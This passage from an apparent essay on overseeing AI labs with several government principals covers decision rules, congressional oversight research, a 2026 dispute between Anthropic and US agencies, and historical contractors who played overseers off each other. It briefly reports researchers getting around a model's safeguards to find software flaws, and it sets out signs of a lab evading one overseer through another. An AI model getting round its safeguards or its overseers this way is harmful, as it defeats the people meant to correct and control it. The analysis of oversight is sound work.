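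A different decision rule can reverse the result. In the first two rows of this table, each body will permit any pace up to its own preferred point.

| Rule | Lab wants 75 | Lab wants 95 | Lab wants 10 | Effect of adding a body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any body may authorize the work | 75 | 80 | 10 | The limit rises or stays the same |
| Any body may stop the work | 30 | 30 | 10 | The limit falls or stays the same |
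| All must agree to change the work | 75 | 80 | 30 | The safe range widens or stays the same |

In the column for a lab that wants a pace of 10, the contractor is more cautious than any of its principals. A power to stop work cannot make such a lab go faster. In the bottom row, the three bodies can agree to order a pace of 30, although reluctant engineers may not do much to carry out the order.

"All must agree" is a dangerous phrase in a project's charter because its effect depends on the decision it covers. It favors the cautious bodies when the decision is whether to start a training run, but it favors the lab when the decision is whether to halt one. The charter needs to state what happens while the bodies disagree.

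The president's power to dismiss officials also affects the range, but only if the extremes lie inside the executive branch. Suppose Commerce prefers 20, Congress 60, the president 70 and the Pentagon 80. The lab can normally settle anywhere from 20 to 80. Once the president brings both departments into line, the range shrinks to 60–70. Firing a cabinet member doesn't narrow the range if the main disagreement is between the president and Congress.

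### Why rivals may catch more

Supporters of several overseers can answer that adding independent inspections makes a problem more likely to be found. If one inspection has a 70 percent chance of finding it, two have a 91 percent chance and three have a 97 percent chance. Rivals also have a motive to look where a friendly overseer would not, since a committee that dislikes the Pentagon has good reason to publicize a flaw in a Pentagon system.

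The inspections also need not take much effort. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for Congress to watch agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, members look for problems themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain when an agency harms them, then respond to the complaints. Outsiders do most of the searching, so Congress learns about problems with little effort. On this view, a shortage of hearings is weak evidence of neglect, because committees may be quiet when nobody has complained.

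Gailmard replies that outsiders may not know the facts that matter. They can report that an agency treated them badly, but not that it could have done its work for half the price. A complaint is also only an allegation until someone calls witnesses or demands records, as Napolio notes, and each committee can leave that work to another.

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on others to report problems, probably works well for AI systems that many people use. Researchers, customers and competitors can notice a released model's faults and report them to whichever body will listen. They can't do this for an unreleased model in a secure data center, where only employees and officials with clearances could raise an alarm. Adding inspectors also helps less there, because if three agencies all rely on test results supplied by the lab, they have in effect made only one inspection.

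Several overseers therefore help most when each has its own access to the lab and its own sources of information. In a secret project where all information comes through one channel, rivalry still has most of its drawbacks but much less of this benefit.

### Tests on real agencies

In the best-known test of how the number of overseers affects their influence, *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) surveyed nearly 2,000 federal executives in 128 agencies and bureaus during the 2007–2009 Congress. According to Vanderbilt University (2014), where the three worked, the more committees monitored and directed an agency, the less influence Congress had over its policy decisions relative to the president.

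CSDI (2014), a Vanderbilt research center, reported in a policy brief that the result held after the researchers accounted for the complexity of an agency's work and its importance to the president's agenda. Either factor could otherwise explain the result, because complicated or politically important agencies may attract both more committees and more attention from the White House.

The survey measured executives' beliefs about influence, and they answered while a Republican president faced a Democratic Congress. It also compared Congress's influence with the president's, so an agency with many committees might be under tighter control overall if the White House gained more influence than Congress lost. In the LSE article *More complex congressional oversight over government agencies means reduced influence*, Clinton (2013) suggests free-riding as one possible cause. He adds that extra committees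 may help individual members win benefits for their constituents even as Congress loses collective influence. If so, members have little reason to give up their seats on those committees.

Members of Congress might dispute how much oversight they neglect. Gibson cites a count of 108 committees and subcommittees with a role in overseeing the Department of Homeland Security. Paul Rosenzweig, a former official there, complained to Gibson of incessant hearings that were very time-consuming to prepare for. He still thought the arrangement left his department freer: "A person with twelve bosses really has none." This is the opinion of one official who was subject to the oversight, but it suggests that committees can hold many hearings and still have little control.

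Napolio tested whether agencies seek out extra overseers. When two agencies with different oversight committees write a rule together, more committees have to agree before Congress can undo it, and each committee can rely more on the others to do the checking. He followed all 496 possible pairs of 32 agencies from 1995 to 2018. In a given year, pairs with different committees wrote a joint rule about 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent for pairs that shared committees. In most of his statistical models, the gap was between four and eight percentage points.

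Napolio also found that pairs of agencies were two to four points more likely to collaborate if working together widened the ideological spread of the overseeing committees for both agencies rather than only one. This fits the room-to-maneuver model, but the result is less certain. The difference is hard to see in the raw figures after the Clinton presidency, and it shrinks when he measures the views of each committee's majority party instead of the whole committee.

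Agencies also collaborate because they need one another's expertise. Napolio replies that this need should lead them to work with agencies in similar fields, which tend to answer to the same congressional committees. He also found that a statute required coordination for only five of the 100 joint rules he sampled. His data cannot show what officials intended. By his logic, Congress would find it hard to correct a joint effort such as the Genesis Mission, which involves 15 agencies, whether or not anyone intended that.

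Research on the military gives a more mixed answer. Scholars of civil-military relations, notably Deborah Avant, have argued that a military service gains freedom when the president and Congress disagree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Harnly (2024) tested this on three Air Force disputes: the attempt to retire the A-10 attack aircraft in 2013–16, the creation of the Space Force in 2017–19, and the repeal of the ban on women flying in combat in 1991–93. She divided each dispute into a phase when the Air Force advised on the decision and a phase when it carried the decision out.

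The Air Force's autonomy rose in three of the six phases and fell in the other three. Congress kept the A-10 flying against the wishes of both the Air Force and the president, and wrote the law so tightly that the service had no discretion in carrying it out. The most important factor was whether the president and Congress shared authority over the issue. The Air Force tended to have more freedom when they did and less when one of them had sole authority, as happened in five of the six phases.

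Harnly picked two of her cases because they seemed likely to contradict the theory, so the even split can't be used to estimate how often divided principals lose control. It does show that disagreement alone is not enough for them to lose it. If one body has sole power over a decision, another body's sympathy may help the agent very little. In a list of principals, the entries showing who holds each power can therefore be more informative than the total number of principals.

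The combat flying dispute also shows that agents do not always want more freedom. Congress repealed the ban, as the Air Force had wished, but left the details open. The executive branch then used that latitude to keep women out of combat assignments, and the Air Force had to train women as fighter pilots and find them other jobs. A lab that has won the safety rule it wanted might likewise prefer a strict statute to a flexible one.

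All three studies concern agencies or a military service, and none measures how strongly anyone's rewards depend on results. The prediction that rivalry leads to weak incentives rests mostly on theory. There is better evidence that extra committees weaken Congress, and Harnly's cases give reason to check which body holds which authority before predicting that a dispute between overseers will give a contractor more freedom.

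### Which assumptions fit an AI lab

The assumption that fits best is that the principals lack information, since officials often can't tell whether a disappointing result was the lab's fault. This uncertainty matters in the weak-incentives model, and it is why audits are valuable in Gailmard's model.

The lab's dislike of risk depends on how much it stands to lose. A company that earns most of its money from commercial customers can treat one government contract as a modest risk. If r·c·σ² is 0.05 instead of 0.5, going from one principal to four reduces the slope only from 0.95 to 0.83. The lab would stand to lose more in a full national project, where the state pays for most of the work. It could also stand to lose more today if a dispute with one agency might bring a supply chain risk designation and frighten off other customers.

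The weak-incentives and inspection models also assume the lab works for either all the principals or none. A real lab can lose the Pentagon's business and keep its other clients. The assumption would fit much better if the lab had a single exclusive contract that tied its researchers and computing power to one government site.

Gailmard assumes that every principal sees every audit result, which is roughly true of public hearings but false of a special access program, where secrecy limits who sees the results. A body cannot free-ride on a report it will never see, but it may still relax because it knows another body is inspecting, and it may lack the clearance to inspect for itself. Gailmard also assumes that all principals are equally able to audit, but few government bodies have the staff and computing power to test a frontier model. The number of players in the volunteer's dilemma should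 therefore be the number of bodies that could do the inspection.

A single scale from caution to speed leaves out disputes over surveillance, weapons and exports. The White House and Congress might be 50 points apart on pace but close on surveillance, so it makes sense to use a separate scale for each issue and to expect the two to trade some concessions across issues.

The room-to-maneuver model also assumes that the principals can see what the lab has done and undo it once they agree. They can reverse a testing schedule or a limit on who may use a model, but even if they agree, they can't recall model weights that the lab has published or a spy has copied. For steps that can't be undone, at least one body needs the power to stop the work beforehand without the others' agreement.

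## Working out which instruction prevails when agencies disagree

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic received instructions from the US government that no company could have followed all at once. Officials bought its AI models, excluded it from contracts, restricted whom it could serve and threatened to compel it to work for the military. In economic models of common agency, principals influence an agent through the rewards they offer. Anthropic's principals also issued orders, so the company, its customers and the agencies had to work out which orders were legally binding and which were negotiating tactics.

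### From a contract to an ultimatum

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public record of the first months, and it begins with the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, since 2024, and the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In using its power to buy, the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The defense secretary or the president could have rejected those terms, but neither did.

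That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth made the demand policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services. His memo bound the department's contracting staff, but it bound a company only if the company signed a contract containing the clause. Again, neither the president nor Congress overruled the policy, though either could have.

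Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," called the company's concerns "understandable" and said that other vendors had never raised them. Then he set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. He would also cut the company off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

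The Pentagon threatened both to exclude the company as a danger and to compel it as indispensable, though neither threat had any legal effect that day. The two positions are hard to reconcile as beliefs, so the threats made more sense as bargaining, because together they left the company no comfortable way to refuse.

### The two sides' reasons

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees are responsible for military operations, and that a supplier that adds limits beyond those in the law takes over some of their decisions. In a four-page memo on March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, added that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable or alter one during a war. He later said the company had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also objected that an Anthropic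 executive had questioned the use of its technology in an active operation, and that the company had argued its case in the press during the talks. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, the Pentagon also considered the two limits too vague. Vague limits may make commanders hesitate because they cannot tell in advance what the contract forbids.

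Anthropic based its argument on what its models could and could not do. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He presented the limits as knowledge of the product's failures, not as advice on how to fight. The company said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that this included the one Michael complained about. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

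The record favors Anthropic on sabotage. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it offered no evidence of a backdoor. But this doesn't affect the Pentagon's argument about authority, because a supplier that can't switch off a delivered model can still decline to provide the next one on the terms its customer wants. Axios' *Scoop* on the White House's plans for the company reported that by late April the Pentagon was running Claude on older contract terms and not receiving the latest updates.

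### Four versions of one exclusion

President Trump posted his order before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, telling all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the six-month phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told every contractor, supplier and partner of the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

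The law behind the designation, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers much less. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command. It gives him no power over other agencies' purchases or a defense contractor's unrelated business. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. The formal letter Anthropic received on March 4 kept to the statute's scope. A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer again went beyond it, telling the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks within 180 days.

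Within a week, the exclusion had applied at different times to every agency, every military contractor's business, national security systems only, and everything on the Pentagon's networks. The day the formal letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The other agencies acted without waiting for anyone to reconcile these versions. The government's central purchasing agency suspended Claude on its shared AI service the same day. The federal personnel office blocked it, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that his department was ending all use, and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency issued stop-work orders. They were following the president, who had the authority to direct them unless a court or Congress stopped him, as a federal court did on March 26.

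The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and in April an appeals court declined to suspend that designation. MeriTalk reported that the company was therefore excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies. Defense contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

### The agencies that wanted the new model

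On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The NSA was one of about 40 organizations with access, according to two anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* on the agency's use of the model. One of them said that use was spreading elsewhere in the Pentagon. The NSA was using Anthropic's model even though its parent department had declared the company a national security risk.

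Hegseth could have ended this with one order, but no report suggests he did. The NSA may not have been defying anyone, since the phase-out still had months to run and Hegseth may have tolerated an exception he did not want to announce. Still, adopting the company's newest model seems inconsistent with phasing the company out.

Other agencies had no access to Mythos. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that one of them was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect banks and power plants. Anthropic was deciding who could join the program, so it had some say in which parts of the government knew what the model could do.

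The White House began its own talks. On April 17 the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Bessent met Amodei, less than seven weeks after Bessent had announced that the Treasury was finished with Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that "there's progress with the White House" but none with the Pentagon. The same official said that the Energy Department worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid and had no stake in the dispute over weapons. When agencies asked the budget office, OMB, whether they could use Mythos, it said it was looking into the matter.

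Later that month the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation. One source described the guidance to Axios as a way to "save face and bring em back in." The president could have ordered Hegseth to withdraw the designation, but it remained in force. On May 19 government lawyers defended it in court while other officials were still working out how to adopt Mythos, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

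Trump put his own position in writing in a national security memorandum on June 5, and it helped both camps. He banned vendors from disabling military AI, which gave the Pentagon a protection it had wanted since the winter. He also told the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*.

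### The June directive and the NSA's loss

A week later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its two newest models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

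Researchers at Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's computing, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them identify and possibly exploit software flaws, according to Anthropic's account in ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Commerce had reason to worry about such a method reaching foreign intelligence services. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reported that Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new model releases.

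The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce relied partly on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence. But for years it had told companies that using software over the internet without receiving the code was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power. Commerce often sends private letters to restrict exports of chips to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

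The president could have withdrawn the letter immediately. A court might also have blocked it, and one of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to get it blocked. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked Lutnick to lift the restriction. Commerce reversed itself before anyone overruled it. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction. On June 30 it terminated the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert. Fable 5 became available to the general public again, but Mythos 5 returned only for US organizations the government had approved.

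In the meantime, part of the government had lost access to the model because of the letter. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NSA analysts had learned they would lose Mythos. The agency's red teams, which attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses, had reportedly used it through Project Glasswing. Older versions may have remained available under earlier arrangements, so the loss was probably partial. It is unclear whether the red teams regained access.

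Nothing suggests that Commerce meant to deprive the NSA of a capability. It was targeting foreigners, and the company's technical limits meant that the NSA was affected too. This problem is less dramatic than a feud between departments but perhaps more common, because an agency can damage another's work without knowing that the work exists.

### Opposite statements in September

On September 2 Lutnick appeared on stage with an Anthropic co-founder and said the company and the government were "in tune together." The next day Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk" at the Pentagon and within the defense industry. "It seems contradictory because it is," said Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, in FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

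Lutnick was describing a relationship, and Michael was describing a legal status more or less correctly, but neither was using a power that day. A California judge had struck down the first designation on August 27, along with Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, but a second designation, under a different statute, still stood. Meanwhile, other agencies were using their own purchasing power. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July, and the Energy Department's top technology official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" it.

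By early December the Pentagon had the stronger legal position on its own contracts. A divided appeals court upheld the second designation on September 25, and Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it. Civilian agencies could still buy Claude, and the president had not gotten the two sides of his administration to agree on a public position.

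### A test for conflicting orders

A lab, an agency lawyer or an outside overseer can sort out most conflicts of this kind with a few checks, in this order:

1. Find the statute, regulation, contract clause or court order behind the instruction, and check that the official followed the required procedure. Without a legal source, treat it as a bargaining position.
2. Identify whom it binds. An order to agencies does not oblige a company to do anything, and a license requirement does not oblige an agency to stop buying.
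3. Compare what the official announced with what the law allows. Only the part within the law is safe to rely on.
4. See whether one course of action satisfies both instructions. A permission to sell is not a duty to sell, so it rarely conflicts with a prohibition.
5. If a real conflict remains, find the lowest official with authority over both bodies and get the decision in writing.

Applied to the messages of 2026, the checks give these answers.

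| Message | Legal force | Who could settle a dispute over it |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's January policy on "any lawful use" | Bound Pentagon contracting staff; bound a lab only if it signed | Defense secretary; president; Congress by law |
| February 24 ultimatum | None until he acted on it | The two negotiating parties; president |
| Trump's February 27 post | Bound agencies until a court blocked it | President; courts |
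| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Went beyond the statute; a court struck it down | Defense secretary; courts |
| Designation under the second statute | Still excludes Anthropic from Pentagon contracts | Defense secretary; president; courts |
| White House talks in April | None | President, or OMB through written guidance |
| Commerce's June 12 letter | Bound Anthropic in practice, on doubtful authority | Commerce; president; courts in narrow cases |
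| Lutnick's "in tune together" | None | No decision to settle |

The June letter shows why the first check isn't enough. Breaking export controls can be a crime, so a company that ignores a doubtful license requirement risks prosecution if a court later upholds it. It is safer to obey the order and then challenge it, as Anthropic's customer did. A legally weak order can therefore control a lab completely until the challenge is decided. This one lasted 18 days, probably less time than any court would have taken to rule on it.

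The last check is hard to use because people close to the president can sound as if they speak for him. A friendly meeting with the chief of staff did not give any agency permission to buy anything. The White House made the same point in April when it told Axios that "any policy announcement will come directly from the President."

If the NSA asks Anthropic for its newest model, the designation still covers the purchase, even if Commerce has no objection and a White House adviser is enthusiastic. The defense secretary is the lowest official who can settle the matter, so the lab should ask him for a written exception. If Commerce and the Pentagon disagree, only the president outranks both. The Super Intelligence Force could bring the dispute to him, but its four leaders include Michael's office and not Commerce, so Lutnick might reasonably doubt its neutrality.

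The contract for a national AI project could settle many of these conflicts by naming the official whose written instruction the lab follows when two agencies disagree. Such a clause couldn't override a statute or a court order, but it could prevent the lab from treating an informal instruction it prefers as the government's decision.

### What the conflict cost each side in control

The Pentagon showed that it would not buy on Anthropic's terms. OpenAI and Google both agreed to "all lawful purposes" in classified settings, although both say that their agreements respect the same two limits that Anthropic drew. If they are right, the Pentagon changed suppliers but gained less freedom than that phrase suggests. The change was also slow, and for half a year the department depended on a supplier that it described as an unacceptable threat. Michael told Vincent on September 10 that about 90 percent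 of the classified work had moved. He called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute, and said that users of one major military system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT.

Some work may also have moved to tools the Pentagon cannot monitor, because it controls which tools are on its network but does not fully control which ones its staff use. An official who uses GenAI.mil told Vincent about paying for Claude at home and finishing in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's account, and the official blamed the platform's missing features rather than the ban.

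In February the president told every agency that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, but by April his staff were looking for a way to resume. The reversal took some of the force out of the White House's threats and gave the next lab that receives one a reason to wait a few weeks before giving in.

Commerce gained the most. One letter took two leading models off the market within a day, and afterward the government had a say in who could use Mythos 5. But labs may now be less willing to cooperate voluntarily. A cyber law expert said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that a lab which distrusts the government's tests has little reason to submit its models. OpenAI has cooperated so far. It showed the government its next models before release and, at officials' request, first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to approved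 customers. Outsiders can't tell how much of that was goodwill and how much was fear of another letter.

Anthropic kept its two limits but lost the military as a customer. It also lost some of its freedom to choose other customers for its most powerful model. The government's mixed signals hurt it further, because companies that wanted to buy Claude could not be sure which part of the government to believe. Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop that others might avoid doing business with it "for fear of becoming the administration's next target."

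## Telling whether a contractor is playing principals against each other

A contractor plays principals against each other when it uses one principal's support to escape or weaken another's control. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic sued the Pentagon, met the president's chief of staff and supplied its newest model to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. At least two of these acts don't fit that definition, though an angry official could claim that all three do. Overseers who apply the label too freely will punish labs for going to court, but if they never apply it, their orders to stop work may no longer have any effect.

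### Three kinds of conduct that look alike

Suppose the host department of a national AI project orders the lab to pause a training run until outside testers have finished. If the lab sues and waits for the ruling, it is using a legal right. The department can lose the suit only if it had no lawful power to give the order. The lab also has a legal right to testify truthfully to a committee that asks about the pause.

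If the lab meanwhile trains a different model for an intelligence agency, and the department knows about it, the lab is serving two clients openly and the pause still holds.

The lab is playing one principal against the other if it instead persuades the intelligence agency to call the paused run urgent and pay for the computing time, then carries on under the agency's contract. The work continues even though the department still has the formal power to stop it.

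Asking the president to overrule the department is a different case, because the president has authority over both bodies. The appeal becomes questionable if the lab gets its answer from an adviser without that authority and treats it as the president's decision.

Overseers can rarely prove what a lab's managers intended, but they can look for these signs:

- The lab takes a request that one body refused to another body and doesn't mention the refusal.
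- It gives two bodies different accounts of the same cost, schedule or test result.
- It cites one body's secrecy rules to withhold something that another body has a right to see.
- It obtains money, an exemption or a new deadline from one body just before another would have used a power against it.
- It continues work that one body stopped, under a different budget or name.

The last sign is the strongest because the loss of control has already happened. The others can have innocent explanations. Estimates change, and a lab may really be unable to show a secret document to an official without clearance. A whistleblower who goes to Congress may also lawfully keep the contact from the host department. In that case it helps to ask what Congress provided. If it received information and then used its own powers, it was doing ordinary oversight.

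An investigator needs both bodies' files, because the contractor's correspondence with either one can look honest on its own. The most useful dates are when the first body refused, when the contractor approached the second, when the first body learned of that approach, and when any change was made to what the contractor was allowed to do.

### A second nuclear weapons laboratory

The physicist Edward Teller came close to a textbook case of playing principals against each other, although he did much of it openly. In 1951 he wanted a second weapons laboratory to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons program, thought its existing laboratory at Los Alamos was enough. Its leading scientific adviser, J. Robert Oppenheimer, agreed.

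After failing to persuade the AEC, Teller took his campaign to the Defense Department and to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. His ally David Griggs, the Air Force's chief scientist, wanted faster thermonuclear research despite Oppenheimer's objections, according to Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020). By late March 1952 Teller had so many supporters that the AEC concluded it would have to build the laboratory. *A Short History of the Laboratory* (1998), published in the laboratory's own magazine, Science & Technology Review, also credits the Air Force's support with breaking the AEC's resistance.

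Hacker (1993), the laboratory's historian, thought this familiar story "partisan, highly colored, and incomplete." *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* gives a larger part to Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory. One of the AEC's five commissioners, Thomas Murray, approached Lawrence in December 1951, so Lawrence did not have to go around the commission. Lawrence sent a young colleague, Herbert York, to sound out the supporters of a second laboratory, and in February he showed Teller a former naval air station at Livermore where his staff already worked. Oppenheimer and the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, later testified that the ready site and its capable young physicists had helped change their minds.

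Teller's outside allies made it hard to refuse the new laboratory, and Lawrence helped by making it easy to approve. The laboratory opened in September 1952 with 123 employees and a projected budget of $600,000. By about 1954 it had well over a thousand employees and a budget of $14 million, even though its first bomb designs had performed so badly that some observers called them "fizzles."

The AEC could still refuse Lawrence on other matters. In 1950 he had persuaded it to build a prototype at Livermore for a giant accelerator that would make bomb materials. The AEC later postponed the full-scale machine, rejected another design and ended the program in August 1952, a month before the weapons laboratory opened. Hacker describes no military service that fought for the accelerator. The lack of a military backer may not fully explain the AEC's refusal, though, because new uranium discoveries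 and cheaper reactors had also removed most of the need for the accelerator.

### Rickover's two posts

Hyman Rickover, a Navy captain, wanted a nuclear-powered submarine. He needed both the Navy, which controlled submarines, and the AEC, which controlled reactors. He persuaded his superiors to make him the Navy's liaison with the AEC, and in August 1948, at his urging, the Navy created a nuclear power branch. The AEC soon set up a matching division, and the Navy ordered Rickover to report to both, according to the think tank CSBA. According to Time's *The Man in Tempo 3*, the AEC at first showed no official interest, and Rickover himself suggested the AEC naval branch that he came to head in 1949.

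Rickover therefore used one principal's backing to move another, but both knew it and both appointed him. He was also an official, not a contractor. The Naval Submarine League describes the result as a joint office that handled everything from research to maintenance, and the Nuclear Museum says the two posts gave him considerable control over the submarine's development. Because he spoke for both the Navy and the AEC, the companies that built the reactors probably found it harder to exploit divisions between the two.

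Rickover's own superiors had more trouble controlling him. The Navy twice passed him over for promotion to rear admiral, which would have forced him to retire in 1953. His supporters in the Senate held up other officers' promotions until the Navy relented. This is a clearer case of escaping control than his holding two posts, because one principal used its power to cancel another's decision about him.

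The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea under nuclear power in January 1955. *Nuclear Navy*, the official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), treats Rickover as the driving force behind the project. The government got its submarines, but it found Rickover very hard to remove, and he stayed in charge until 1982.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The Air Force wanted a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refueling. The idea had military backing from the start. The earliest letters that Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* cites on the bomber project's origins include those Generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay sent in 1946 to the head of the wartime atomic bomb project.

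The Fairchild company ran the first studies. In the 1950s General Electric worked on an engine that passed air directly through the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney worked on one that carried the heat in liquid metal. The Air Force and the AEC shared the cost. Many scientists doubted that an aircraft could carry enough shielding to protect its crew and still be useful. A crash could also scatter radioactive material. The Eisenhower administration cut the program in 1953, restored much of it and then declined to commit to an early flight, which members of the Joint Committee kept demanding. York, who had become the Pentagon's research chief, was among the skeptics.

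President Kennedy canceled the program in March 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion. No aircraft had flown on nuclear power.

The contractors had good reason to encourage their supporters in the Air Force and Congress, and they lobbied for the work. Still, the history seems more like a long disagreement among principals than a contractor's scheme. For most of the period, supporters could not get a firm commitment to fly the aircraft and opponents could not get the project cancelled, so the compromise was more research, which the companies were paid to do. In the room-to-maneuver model, the companies were working within the range of outcomes that their overseers could not agree to change. A project's survival despite expert doubts is therefore weak evidence that anyone is playing principals against each other.

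### Itek and the spy satellite camera

In the early 1960s the CIA and the Air Force shared control of American spy satellites through the National Reconnaissance Office. Its director, Brockway McMillan, was also under secretary of the Air Force and wanted a single manager for all the satellites. Albert Wheelon, the CIA's science chief, wanted the agency to develop its own.

Both sides began studying a new satellite camera that could search large areas, and they told each other little. The Air Force side had begun its studies by November 1963. According to the NRO's history of the HEXAGON satellite, the CIA learned of them only informally, in August 1964. Wheelon thought it shameful to hear such news from private industry. McMillan knew little more about FULCRUM, the CIA's camera. In February 1965 his only written information on it was some charts from the previous August.

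Itek, a small camera company in the Boston area, worked for both sides. FULCRUM was expected to bring it four times as much work as its existing satellite program. But Itek's engineers distrusted the CIA's rotating design, which they thought made sense only if the camera had to scan an angle of at least 120 degrees. At a meeting on February 21, 1965, Wheelon asked his staff whether that angle was a requirement. Two of them said it wasn't, but a third, who handled the contracts, then came in and said it was. Someone at the meeting told Itek's program manager not to raise the issue with the expert panel that was about to review the project.

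On February 24, with the panel in town, Itek's managers decided to give up FULCRUM. One of them, Walter Levison, called Colonel Paul Worthman on McMillan's staff and asked for advice. Worthman told him to inform the CIA's director immediately. Itek's president couldn't reach the director and told a senior aide instead. Levison went to see McMillan and the panel's chairman that afternoon, and Wheelon joined the conversation.

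Some people at the CIA suspected that Itek had a secret deal with McMillan's side, because they thought it wouldn't have given up so much work without a promise. Robert Perry, who wrote an earlier history for the NRO, considered this very unlikely, since McMillan had already told Itek that he distrusted its approach and preferred Eastman Kodak. Itek had also repeatedly asked Wheelon to let McMillan be briefed on FULCRUM, and Wheelon had refused. Itek would have had less reason to ask if it had been secretly helping McMillan.

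Some evidence does suggest that Itek was playing the NRO and the CIA against each other. Itek called McMillan's staff before it reached anyone at the CIA, and by September 1965 the NRO had asked Kodak to plan for handing its rival design to Itek. But Kodak was short of capacity by then, which could explain the transfer even if the NRO had promised Itek nothing earlier. Both histories also come from the NRO's side of the quarrel, and Worthman, who took the call, co-wrote one of them. On this evidence, Itek was using its right to turn down work, though it handled its exit clumsily.

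Itek gained little from the rivalry. The CIA quickly moved its work to Perkin-Elmer, which it had kept under contract as a backup since June 1964. Another contractor, Lockheed, was caught between the two sides. When McMillan tried to settle a long-delayed contract in June 1965, Wheelon told the company that the CIA's director did not want it to sign. Lockheed had funded its own work for part of the dispute.

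The CIA could stall this way because, as Perry put it, "No reliable enforcement mechanism existed." McMillan could issue orders, but he had to ask the deputy defense secretary, Cyrus Vance, to enforce them, and Vance disliked settling small quarrels.

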